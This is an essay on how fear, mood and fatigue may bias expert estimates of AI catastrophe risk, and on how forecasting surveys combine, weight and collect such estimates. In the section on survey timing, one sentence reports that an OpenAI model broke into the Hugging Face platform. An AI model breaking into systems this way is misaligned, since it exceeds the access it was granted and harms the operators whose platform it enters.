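Valentine replied that the essay was not meant to refute the case for AI risk. Valentine's point was that we can't tell from a persuasive argument whether fear has exaggerated the danger, since we would expect persuasive arguments either way. Another reader thought this went too far because, unless the emotional effect is overwhelming, a strong argument is still some evidence, especially when it also convinces leading researchers.

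Examples from history don't settle the matter, because both Valentine and one reader chose cases whose outcomes we already know. Valentine gave examples of worried people who were wrong, and the reader compared Valentine's advice to telling people to relax about COVID-19 in early 2020, when worried people were right.

Valentine suggested checking whether the situation in 2028 felt much the same as in 2025, only more dire. Readers objected that most forecasters didn't expect AGI by then, so an uneventful 2028 would prove little. In November 2026 some forecasters moved their dates earlier, which makes the test somewhat fairer. If AI has not replaced the best human AI researchers by the end of 2028, those forecasters will have been wrong about something important. But this would mainly discredit their timelines, because a danger that arrives late may be just as large.

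Another reader proposed looking at what people pay attention to. The reader argued that timelines provoke more emotion than their importance for strategy warrants, while research into how AI models work internally is important but provokes less emotion. A community driven by emotion would therefore talk too much about timelines. The reader's impression was that most people in AI safety fit this description, though a distinct group does not. Testing this would first require agreement on how much attention each topic deserves.

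The most practical proposal came from a reader who suggested giving people a standard mood questionnaire to see whether they feel worse after becoming convinced of the risk. That alone would not show whether mood affects belief, since a convinced person has reason to feel worse. The reader also suggested checking whether people who take up exercise or meditation become less likely to believe in the risk, which is closer to an experiment that could distinguish between the four explanations.

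### Motives for a low estimate

If emotions and interests are a reason to doubt high estimates of AI risk, they are also a reason to doubt low ones. Believing that the future will be fine is more pleasant than believing that one's children may not grow up. In a Pew Research Center survey, 56% of 1,013 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts may be more optimistic because they know more, but 76% of them also expected AI to benefit them personally, which gives them a reason to hope that it goes well.

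People can also lower their estimates by not thinking about the danger. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* introduces a measure of "AI pessimism aversion", an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that comes from neglecting its dangers. Among 543 people from several countries, scores on this measure overlapped strongly with answers to simple questions about whether they viewed AI positively or negatively, so it may measure little more than how much people like AI. To show that avoidance lowers estimates, researchers would need to find people who give low numbers because they haven't considered the danger, rather than because they considered it and concluded that the risk is low.

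Career choices and job security can also affect the estimates that surveys collect. Kestin and Soares note that people who expect AI to be dangerous may be less likely to become AI researchers. Those who do join an AI company may find it risky to sound worried. *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI warned in October 2026 that their dismissals could discourage other staff from raising concerns. Fear of losing her job might lead an employee who believes the risk is 20% to tell a survey 5%, especially if she doubts that it is anonymous.

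Safety researchers have the opposite interest, since their work matters more if the danger is great. Believing in the danger can also be exciting. Rodriguez remembers a "high" on first becoming convinced of existential risks, and Greenberg says this is common because people like to feel that they know something important to the fate of the world.

These pressures may partly cancel out in the average of a survey that includes both safety researchers and AI company staff. But even if that average were about right, the two groups would disagree more than their evidence warrants.

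## How should estimates from anxious or tired experts be combined and weighted?

Survey organisers should give every expert equal weight, combine the estimates with a median or an average of log-odds, and publish a range that allows for a mood the whole group may have shared. Averaging removes most of the error caused by one person's bad day, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares. Giving anxious or tired experts less weight barely improves the combined estimate if their moods are random, and makes it worse if the best-informed experts are also the most worried.

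### The parts of an estimate

We can write an expert's estimate, in log-odds, as a sum of four parts:

estimate = common judgment + lasting difference + personal shift + shared shift

The common judgment is what the experts would say on average if they were calm and rested. The lasting difference is how far an expert usually is from that average, because of what she has read, how she reasons and perhaps an anxious temperament. The personal shift is the effect of her mood and sleep that day, and the shared shift is the effect of feelings the whole group has at the time.

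Suppose the common judgment is 25%, or −1.10 in log-odds. One expert is usually 0.5 above it. She is in a good mood today, which lowers her estimate by 0.2, but a recent incident has alarmed her and everyone else, which raises it by 0.3. Her total is −0.50, so she answers 38%.

If 59 experts answer, as at the summit, and their personal shifts are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of those shifts has a standard deviation of 0.5/√59, or about 0.07. Near 25%, that is little more than one percentage point. But averaging doesn't reduce a shift of 0.3 shared by all the experts, which moves 25% to 31% whether 59 experts answer or 5,000.

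With these figures, the mean squared error from emotion is 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34 for a single expert, and about three-quarters of it comes from her personal shift. For 59 experts it is about 0.094, and more than 95% of it comes from the shared shift. How an adviser slept therefore matters to a minister who relies on her alone, but that week's news matters more to someone reading a large survey.

Lasting differences between experts matter more than personal moods, even in a large survey. If the standard deviation of these differences is 1.5, randomly choosing 59 experts leaves an error of about 0.20, three times the error from personal mood shifts. Organisers also rarely choose experts at random. If the field attracts worriers, and their temperament raises their estimates, the group's common judgment is too high, even if organisers wait for a calmer week to survey them.

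### From laboratory effects to percentage points

The shifts of 0.5 and 0.3 are assumptions, but we can compare them with the experiments on fear, where the average correlation (*r*) between fear and estimates of likelihood was 0.17. For two groups of equal size, this corresponds to a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, using the formula 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²).

To convert this to log-odds, we need to know how widely experts' estimates vary. The middle half of the summit's answers spans 1.8, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 if the answers follow a bell curve. AI researchers as a whole probably differ more than that, so 1.5 is a reasonable guess. Fear would then add 0.35 × 1.5, or about 0.52, and an estimate of 10% would become 16%. Other assumptions give quite different results:

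| Correlation | Standard deviation of log-odds | Shift | 10% becomes | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 13% | 30% |
| 0.17 | 1.5 | 0.52 | 16% | 36% |
| 0.17 | 2.65 | 0.91 | 22% | 45% |

The bottom row is for a panel split equally between people who agree with the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's discussions and people who agree with the sceptics. It shows a flaw in the conversion, which assumes that the effect of fear grows in proportion to how much people disagree. Fear shouldn't affect an expert more just because some sceptics have joined the panel. AI experts disagree largely because they accept different arguments, and fear may have little effect on which arguments they accept.

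The calculation is therefore only an illustration. The correlation of 0.17 is also probably somewhat too high, and the shift of 0.52 is the difference between a group in which everyone is frightened and one in which nobody is. If a scare reached only half of the experts, their average would rise by half as much. But fear of AI itself could have a larger effect than the unrelated fears in most experiments.

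Even so, a shift of 0.52 is smaller than the disagreement among experts. It is less than a third of the range covered by the middle half of the summit's answers, and about a tenth of the gap between the concerned participants and the sceptics. It would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to only 0.2%.

### How much of forecasters' error is noise

Satopää and colleagues measured the noise in forecasts of political and economic events, which nobody can do for estimates of AI catastrophe. They used a tournament that the US intelligence community's research arm sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of the year.

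The researchers gave each forecast a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 30% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.09. The main analysis used forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known, and each comparison included between 87 and 191 questions.

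Their statistical model divides forecasters' error into bias, noise and missing information. They estimate that eliminating noise would reduce ordinary forecasters' Brier scores by about 50%, while either eliminating bias or supplying all the missing information would reduce them by about 25%.

Superforecasters scored 0.08 on average, compared with 0.19 for untrained people working alone, and lower noise accounted for about half of the difference. The tournament's organisers also gave some forecasters a tutorial on reasoning about probability, which warned against common biases. It improved their accuracy, but almost entirely by reducing noise.

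Noise in this model includes everything unrelated to the outcome, such as memory lapses and the difficulty of turning a vague hunch into a number. Moods cause an unknown part of that noise, so these results don't mean that half of forecasters' error comes from their moods.

Averaging may not remove all of the noise either. Frightening news might make every forecaster estimate too high on one question, and a cheerful week might make them all estimate too low on another. These errors count as noise because they have no consistent direction across questions, but averaging doesn't remove them because the forecasters share the same error on each question.

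### Mean, median or average of log-odds

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, the same researchers later compared ways of combining the tournament's forecasts (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022). Taking a simple mean of untrained people's probabilities improved on the individuals' Brier scores by about 0.05. Lower noise improved the scores by 0.07, but more bias and some lost information worsened them by 0.02. Averaging on a scale much like log-odds removed noise and left bias almost unchanged. If a shared shift acts as a bias, we should expect it to remain after averaging too.

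*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that averaging probabilities can add bias, because errors near 0% or 100% affect the mean unevenly. Suppose three experts would all say 10% when calm. Gloom adds 1 to the first expert's log-odds, elation subtracts 1 from the second's, and the third feels as usual, so they answer 23%, 4% and 10%. The moods cancel in log-odds, and the median and the average of log-odds both stay at 10%, but the mean of the probabilities rises to 12.4%. Random moods can therefore raise the mean estimate for an unlikely catastrophe.

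This example compares four rules for combining estimates. When calm, five experts answer 2%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 80%. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. The geometric mean of odds averages the experts' log-odds and converts the result back to a probability.

| Rule | All calm | Everyone shifts by 0.3 | Only the highest expert shifts by 1.5 | Only the middle expert shifts by 1.5 |
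|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33% | 38% | 36% | 40% |
| Median | 25% | 31% | 25% | 50% |
| Trimmed mean | 28% | 34% | 28% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 24% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Every rule carries a shift shared by all five experts into the combined estimate. The rules differ more when only one expert is upset. The median and the trimmed mean don't change if the highest estimate rises further, but with only five experts, the median doubles if the middle expert panics. The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whichever expert is upset, because it averages log-odds and so divides her shift of 1.5 by five.

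The median becomes much steadier with more experts, because several others will have answers close to the middle one. If the log-odds follow a bell curve, the median still varies by chance about 25% more than an average of log-odds. But it has an advantage if a scare affects only people who already give high estimates, because the median then stays the same.

The geometric mean of odds also has trouble with answers of 0%, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Researchers have to replace the zero with a small number, and their choice can matter a lot. Satopää's group used 0.01% in one of their two studies and 1% in the other. If the lowest of our five calm experts had said 0% instead of 2%, replacing the zero with 0.01% would give a combined estimate of 10%, while replacing it with 1% would give 21%. The median would be 25% either way.

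Good evidence supports using medians in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament on existential risks, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. This was on short-run questions, and the medians still did no better than extending current trends. A median is probably the safest choice for a published survey, ideally alongside the geometric mean of odds, so that readers can see whether the choice of method makes a difference.

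Combining forecasts through a prediction market might reduce a shift that the forecasters share. In the geopolitical tournament, Satopää and colleagues found that markets reduced both bias and noise and did best among the methods that needed no record of past accuracy. A calm trader can profit by betting against frightened ones. But nobody could collect winnings after human extinction, so traders would have little reason to bet on it, however likely they thought it was.

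### Pushing an average away from 50%

Researchers often *extremise* a combined forecast by pushing it further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number greater than 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates why with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one toss land heads, so each gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads. If they saw the same toss, the best combined forecast is also two-thirds. If they saw different tosses, they have seen two heads between them, and the best forecast is three-quarters.

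Extremising makes sense when experts have different evidence. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremising, while those from widely different sources need a lot. Many AI experts read the same reports and know each other's arguments, so they are more like collaborators.

Extremising also enlarges a shared shift, because it multiplies the shift too. If we double the log-odds of the combined estimate, a calm panel's 25% becomes 10% and a frightened panel's 31% becomes 17%, so the shift in log-odds grows from 0.3 to 0.6. Near 50%, extremising can push the two panels' estimates in opposite directions. A calm panel's 45% falls to 40%, while the same panel's estimate when frightened rises from 52% to 55%, so the gap grows from 7 percentage points to 15.

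It isn't clear that we should push estimates of AI catastrophe away from 50%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends pushing estimates away from the base rate instead, which is how often such events normally happen. If the base rate were 1%, doubling the distance from it in log-odds would turn 25% into 92%, whereas doubling the distance from 50% would turn it into 10%. The paper's method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. Nobody knows the base rate of AI catastrophes, so organisers should not adjust the combined estimate.

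### Combining dates

Timeline estimates cause a different problem, because dates have no upper limit. If four experts expect AGI in 2030, 2032, 2035 and 2040, and a fifth says 2500, the mean is 2127 but the median is 2035. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) shows with simulated data that when extreme errors are common enough, an average may never settle on a stable value, however many experts take part. Real forecasts in several fields have errors of this kind. Cooke, a mathematician who has worked on expert judgment since the 1980s, advises against combining single best guesses at all.

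He recommends asking each expert for a probability distribution and combining the distributions. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the true number was 200. The median of their combined distributions was close to 200. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared the two methods across 49 studies. Averaging the experts' middle estimates typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining their distributions did.

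Combining distributions means averaging the probabilities experts give to each date, not the ends of their ranges. Suppose one expert is 90% sure AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2031, and another is 90% sure it will arrive between 2045 and 2055. Averaging the ends gives a range from 2036 to 2043, when neither expert expects AGI to arrive. Averaging the probabilities keeps both of the original periods as possibilities.

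This protects the result from a single wild answer, but not from a shared shift.

### Weights based on past accuracy

Equal weights may seem wasteful if some experts are much better than others. Cooke's *Classical Model* weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions, such as the salmonella question. These questions come from the experts' own field and have answers that the organisers know or soon will. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the method.

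For each question, an expert typically gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the answer. The organisers then calculate two scores for each expert. The first, statistical accuracy, is the probability that an expert whose ranges were right 90% of the time would do at least this badly by chance. If seven of ten answers fall outside her ranges, that probability is roughly 1 in 110,000. The second score is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can be right by giving a wide enough range. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight.

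Cooke and colleagues tested the method on studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions, using about 80% of the questions in each study to set the weights and the rest to check them. The weighted combination got a better overall score than equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. It scored better because its ranges were narrower, although its statistical accuracy was slightly worse.

Experts' weights can be unstable when they are based on few questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, the researchers calculated weights from every set of 13 questions. Only eight experts ever got any weight. For seven of them, it ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions the researchers left out.

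Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in accuracy only because of "random stressors", such as distraction or fatigue. They randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were only random, the original panels should have looked much like the scrambled ones, but they didn't. For example, the experts' average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three or so expected by chance.

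This shows that differences between experts are not just random from question to question. It is less informative about sleep, because an expert who slept badly is tired for the whole session. Scrambling would mix her poor answers with other people's, just as it would if she were always a poor judge. But if she answers the calibration questions in the same session as the others, her weight will fall to the extent that tiredness has made her less accurate, without anyone having to ask how she slept.

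For AI catastrophe, however, there are no similar questions with known answers. Organisers could weight experts by their accuracy on short-run questions about AI progress, but in the 2022 tournament, this accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk. These weights would therefore probably change the combined estimate little, and we would have no good reason to think the change was an improvement.

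The result of weighting experts by accuracy could also depend on which questions the organisers chose. On four measures of AI progress, domain experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Weights based only on the AI-progress questions would favour the domain experts, who also tend to see more long-run danger from AI (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). These weights might reward real insight, but they would also reward someone who expected rapid progress only because she was frightened or excited.

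Without suitable questions, organisers might weight experts by seniority or reputation instead. Cooke warns in the magazine Resources that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status.

### Weights based on feelings

Organisers could instead ask experts how anxious or tired they are and give less weight to estimates from those who report high levels of either. Even if anxiety or tiredness did add noise, this weighting would hardly improve the combined estimate.

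Suppose calm experts' estimates vary around the right answer with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, and anxiety adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance is 2.25 for a calm expert and 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 for an anxious one. The best weights are inversely proportional to these variances, so an anxious expert should get 90% of the weight of a calm one. If 30 of 59 experts are anxious, using these weights instead of equal ones reduces the error of the average by about 0.1%.

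If anxiety consistently raises estimates, giving anxious experts less weight helps more. When fear adds 0.3 to the estimates of half the experts, the average rises by 0.15. Halving the weight of the frightened experts reduces the increase to 0.10, and leaving them out removes it. But this works only if the frightened experts know no more than the calm ones. As the survey results on worried experts showed, the same evidence about AI risk could cause both worry and high estimates.

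Consider ten experts, four of whom have seen alarming test results that the others haven't. When calm, these four would say 33%, which is the right answer given everything the panel knows. But they are frightened, so they say 40%. The other six say 15%. Averaging the log-odds gives these results:

| Weight of each worried expert | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Same as the others | 23% |
| Half as much | 20% |
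| None | 15% |

Fear has distorted the four experts' estimates, but giving them less weight moves the result further from 33%, because the experts' information matters more than the distortion. If the test results had been a false alarm, giving the estimates less weight would have improved the result, but the organisers can't tell from a mood questionnaire whether the alarm is false.

Weighting by mood also gives experts a reason to hide their feelings. If admitting to anxiety makes an expert's estimate count for less, she may say she is calm, especially if she thinks the danger is urgent and wants people to listen. The organisers would then give less weight to anxious experts who were honest than to those who lied. They would also be less able to find out whether mood affects estimates, because the answers about mood would be unreliable.

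Organisers who distrust a frightened expert's estimate of 40% should also distrust a cheerful expert's 2%, because happy people tend to give lower probabilities for bad events. Giving less weight only to anxious experts would tend to lower the combined estimate, whatever the evidence. People who already thought the risk was exaggerated would therefore have a reason to support such a rule.

A tired expert may give too little weight to recent evidence or repeat an old estimate. Organisers can look for this without asking about sleep. Satopää and colleagues found that using only the most recent forecasts reduced noise and made somewhat better use of forecasters' information, as did giving more weight to people who had been accurate before and who often updated their forecasts. But an expert can have good reasons for not changing her estimate, and someone who checks the news compulsively may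 change hers too often. It would be safer to ask everyone to reconsider their estimates after important news than to penalize those who haven't changed them.

### Equal weights, repeated answers and a range

Equal weights are the best default for estimates of AI catastrophe. Some experts surely judge the risk better than others, but nobody has a reliable way to tell which. Equal weights also give experts no reason to lie about how they feel. An organiser might still leave out an estimate for reasons unrelated to how high or low it is, for example if an expert asks to withdraw it because she was ill that day. It would be best to set such rules before seeing any estimates.

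Asking each expert more than once can reduce the personal shift. If an expert answers on four separate days, and doesn't just repeat the number she remembers, the standard deviation of her average personal shift falls from 0.5 to 0.25. That is a large gain for someone who relies on a single adviser. When the answers of 59 experts are averaged, the standard deviation of the панel's average personal shift falls from 0.07 to 0.03, which hardly matters next to a shared shift of 0.3.

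In a large survey, repeated answers are more useful for measuring noise. If the differences between experts' first and second answers have a standard deviation of 0.7, then single answers vary from one occasion to another with a standard deviation of 0.7/√2, or about 0.5. Some of this variation would come from ordinary inconsistency and learning, so it is an upper limit on the effect of mood. Organisers shouldn't simply give the most weight to the most consistent experts, because an expert can be consistent by repeating a figure she settled on years ago.

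None of this removes a shared shift, so organisers should state how much one could matter. They can add a plausible shift to the combined log-odds and subtract it, then convert the results back to probabilities. For a combined estimate of 25%, this gives:

| Shared shift of up to | Range |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20–31% |
| 0.52 | 17–36% |

The range only shows what the estimate could be if the experts shared a shift of this size. It isn't a confidence interval, because nobody has measured how often such shifts occur among AI experts. But it may be enough to tell whether emotion matters for a particular decision. A government that would regulate AI more strictly if the risk were above 10% would do so anywhere in either range. If its threshold were 30%, a shared shift of 0.3 could change the decision, so it would be worth asking the experts again at a calmer time.

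When most of a panel is frightened, the organisers may suspect that a calm panel would have given a lower estimate, so they can extend the range further down than up. But they shouldn't lower the central estimate by a fixed amount, because whatever frightened the experts may also have given them good reason to raise their estimates.

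## How should a forecasting exercise be designed to limit these effects?

Organisers should record when each person answers, keep sessions under an hour, collect private estimates before anyone reads advocacy or hears other people's views, and ask again later. These steps take little effort, but researchers have tested only some of them on probability estimates and the rest only on other kinds of judgment. No known trial has tested whether any of them reduces the effect of mood on estimates of AI risk.

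| Design choice | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|
| Letting time pass after a frightening event | Probability estimates, in one small study |
| Shorter sessions and breaks | Other judgments |
| Controlling what people read first | Probability estimates |
| Supplying known probabilities | Probability estimates |
| Changing the order of questions | Untested |
| Private first answers | Other judgments |
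| Having to justify an answer | Other judgments |
| Pointing out the source of a feeling | Probability estimates, with mixed results |
| Discussion | Probability estimates, for accuracy but not for mood |
| A second answer days or weeks later | Other judgments |

### When to ask

It seems sensible to wait until a fright has passed before asking experts for their estimates. The Oxford candidates' ratings fell after their exam, which offers a little support, but few of them gave ratings then, and they also knew by that point how the exam had gone.

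Waiting may not help someone who has already given an estimate while upset. In *The Enduring Impact of Transient Emotions on Decision Making* (2009), Andrade and Ariely used a film clip to make some people angry before they accepted or rejected unfair offers of money. The angry people rejected more offers, and they kept doing so after the anger had faded, apparently because they remembered their earlier choices. An expert who puts the risk at 40% in the week of an alarming incident may likewise still say 40% in a calm month. The experiment tested bargaining, not forecasting, so it is only a reason for caution.

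Organisers can't reliably schedule a survey for a week without major AI news. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answers a new survey about once a month. The survey on AGI timelines was open from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about METR's measure of the longest software task, in human expert time, that AI can complete with 80% success. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on 8 May METR published a result of just over three hours for a new Anthropic model. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, but some of them may have known about the new result and others could not have.

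The next survey came closer to being affected by news. It included a question about when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds, and it closed on 10 June. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. This didn't count as restricting a release, because the models were already out, but it would surely have been on respondents' minds if the survey had still been open.

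Keeping a survey open for less time reduces the chance that something alarming happens partway through and affects the later answers. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) ran monthly surveys of experts and trained forecasters, each open for about ten days. Whatever the length, organisers should record the time of every answer and revision so that they can compare answers from before and after an alarming event.

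Organizers should also prominently publish the dates when experts answered. In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a survey in which experts gave high probabilities of catastrophe from AI. The article also mentioned that an OpenAI model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face a week earlier. The experts had answered between September and November 2025, but a reader might assume that they were reacting to the break-in.

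### How long a session should last

In his 1991 guide to expert judgment, *Experts in Uncertainty*, Cooke advises limiting sessions to one hour. This is practical advice and doesn't come from an experiment that compared session lengths.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel mostly stays within the limit. Each survey has five or six questions, and the institute tells experts to expect 30 to 40 minutes. In the first three surveys, the median expert took 44 minutes and the median superforecaster took 90. The clock stopped whenever people left the survey page, even to look something up, so the real times were probably longer.

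*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the survey that Axios reported, covered 24 kinds of AI risk, each under two scenarios, as well as who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it. To keep the survey manageable, the researchers asked experts to rate only the risks they knew about and to pick up to three top concerns instead of ranking all 24. They also limited the severity scale to five levels, although this left financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a category.

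The evidence that long sessions reduce accuracy comes from judgments other than probability estimates, mainly stock analysts' forecasts, which become slightly less accurate over a day. If probability estimates decline similarly, accuracy on the fifth question in a survey would be only about 0.11 standard deviations lower. A break in a 40-minute survey therefore seems optional. Letting experts save the survey and finish it the next day may be more useful, because those who have slept badly could then stop.

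### What people read first

What people have just read or heard can change their probability estimates, as the newspaper experiment and the Harvard event showed. So an organiser who wants to know what experts already think should ask for their estimates before giving them anything persuasive to read.

Before the February 2026 summit, attendees could read one another's memos, and several popular ones argued for paying more attention to the danger that people use AI to seize power. In the summit survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for this problem. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared certain views, shown them memos by prominent members of the group, and then presented the poll as what leaders in the field think.

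One of the organisers agreed that some people had answered after reading the memos and the agenda, but thought many had answered beforehand. The organisers highlighted some memos at first, but soon sorted them by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones did badly. Many attendees had also thought about these questions long before the summit. The organiser admitted to not having the full data, so the dispute is unresolved.

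The disputed memos concerned priorities, and it isn't clear that they affected the estimates of extinction or disempowerment. But the organisers could have avoided the argument by opening the memo site after the survey closed. They could also have recorded when each person first opened a memo, or given a random half of the attendees early access, which would have let them measure the memos' effect.

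A forecasting exercise could also supply objective probabilities so that people rely less on their feelings. Hayakawa and Marian (2022) tested this idea in *Communicating risk*. They asked 80 online participants to imagine ten medical choices, such as whether to get a flu shot. For each choice, participants learned how often people suffer either from the disease or from the treatment. They then estimated how likely they were to suffer from each and rated how bad it would be.

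The supplied figures helped only modestly. When a figure rose by one percentage point, estimates rose by only about a third of a point. When the figure was low, averaging 16%, participants estimated about 41% if the effects seemed very bad to them and 29% if they seemed milder. Supplying a figure made the link between how bad an outcome seemed and how likely it seemed about equally strong among older and younger participants. Without a figure, the link was stronger among older participants.

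The link may not be causal, because Hayakawa and Marian didn't vary how bad each outcome seemed, and participants may have had reasons to think their own risk differed from the average. If it is causal, it could raise all experts' estimates of AI risk together, since nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be extremely bad. For the same reason, it would do little to explain why experts disagree.

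Nobody can supply an objective probability of AI catastrophe, but organisers can supply background figures, as the Forecasting Research Institute does. When the institute asked what share of American work hours would involve generative AI by 2030, it told participants that the current share was 2%, but a later version of the source put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast was 18%. If people adjust upwards from the figure they are given, a figure that is too low could make everyone's forecast too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this kind of anchoring among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. However, irrelevant percentages didn't influence participants in the medical study, so people don't simply copy any number they see.

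### The order of the questions

An expert may become uneasy after estimating the chances of a deadly cyberattack, a slide into authoritarianism and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Her next estimate may then be higher than if that question had come first. The newspaper experiment makes this plausible, but no known study has tested it on AI questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute groups its questions by theme. Its May and June 2026 survey covered major risks, and it planned to ask about AI's benefits in the next one. If the theme affects people's mood, estimates of catastrophe would be too high in the first survey and estimates of benefits too optimistic in the second. The institute could check this by moving one or two questions from each survey into the other for a random half of the panel.

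Within a survey, the simplest solution is to put the questions in a random order for each person. Order still affects the answers, but it no longer always affects the same question. Organisers can also measure fatigue and unease without collecting extra data, by comparing the answers of people who got a question early with those who got it late. When questions build on one another, a random order can be confusing, so organisers can shuffle whole blocks of questions instead. Saeri and colleagues do not mention random ordering in their published methods.

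### Private answers and written reasons

If experts hear one another's estimates before giving their own, one frightened person can influence the whole group. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions, such as how many crimes of a certain kind had occurred in Switzerland. Some students saw other people's answers and could revise their own. Their answers grew more alike without becoming more accurate as a group, and they grew more confident. The students were estimating quantities, not probabilities, but collecting a private first answer from each expert is easy and preserves a record of what she thought before hearing the others.

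Asking experts to justify their answers might also reduce the effect of feelings. In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) showed people a film clip that either made them angry or didn't, then asked them to judge unrelated, fictional cases of negligence. Anger made people more punitive if they thought their answers were anonymous. The effect was smaller if they expected to explain their answers afterwards to someone whose views they didn't know. People who expected to explain their answers were just as angry as the others but paid more attention to the facts of the case.

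That experiment concerned blame, and nobody seems to have repeated it with estimates of AI risk. Its participants also didn't know what their audience thought, which matters because an expert who has to defend her estimate to worried colleagues, or to an employer that sells AI, can guess which number will please them. Organisers could instead ask for a written explanation and show it, without her name, to people with a range of views.

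Some current exercises already collect written reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts to explain their forecasts and gives prizes for the best explanations as well as for accuracy. Experts wrote an average of 92 words per question. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts could explain their ratings in writing, and other participants read the explanations anonymously. Neither exercise tested whether writing reasons changed the estimates. It may not remove the effect of fear, since a frightened expert may still be able to argue persuasively for an estimate that her fear produced.

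Organisers could also invite experts to notice where their feelings come from. In *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, Yip and Côté (2013) made some participants anxious about giving a speech. Anxiety reduced risk-taking more among people who were poor at understanding emotions than among those who were good at it. This difference disappeared when the researchers told participants that the speech was making them anxious. These experiments measured risk preference, whereas Gasper and Clore studied risk estimates, which are closer to what experts give in a forecasting exercise. They found that a similar hint worked only on people low in trait anxiety, unless participants also set out to judge by the facts.

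A survey might open with an instruction such as "If you are worried or tired today for reasons unrelated to AI, try to set that aside and base your estimates on the evidence." The instruction is unlikely to do harm, though it could make some people overcorrect, and it can't help with fear of AI itself.

### Discussion

Discussion lets experts share evidence, but it may also spread alarm. Organisers often try to get the evidence without the alarm by using the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Experts can instead debate directly until they agree on a forecast. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes mixed evidence on this approach.

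The best evidence that discussion makes forecasts more accurate comes from the geopolitical tournament described earlier. Its organisers randomly assigned some people to online teams, and they gave more accurate probabilities than those who worked alone. But on many of the questions, one member could look up something useful for the others. Team members also found out fairly soon who had been right, which doesn't happen with forecasts of extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people concerned about AI and sceptics, weeks of structured argument barely narrowed the gap between them.

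Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method with 272 experts. In October and November 2025, participants saw charts of the previous round's answers and comments from other experts, along with an AI-written summary. In the example the researchers published, about AI systems that pursue their own goals, the summary begins with experts who predict substantial or severe harm and ends with those who find the danger implausible. Someone who read only the first lines would get an alarming impression. Organisers could easily show half the participants the reassuring comments first to test whether the order affects their answers.

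Anonymity removes some pressure to agree with famous colleagues and means that participants don't have to watch a frightened person speak, but alarming comments can still frighten them. A final consensus doesn't show that the group has overcome a shared fear, because people who are afraid of the same thing may agree quickly.

### A second answer

People can improve an estimate by making it twice and averaging the results. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person when the second guess was immediate, and about a third when it came three weeks later,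 probably because people had forgotten their first guess and thought about the question afresh.

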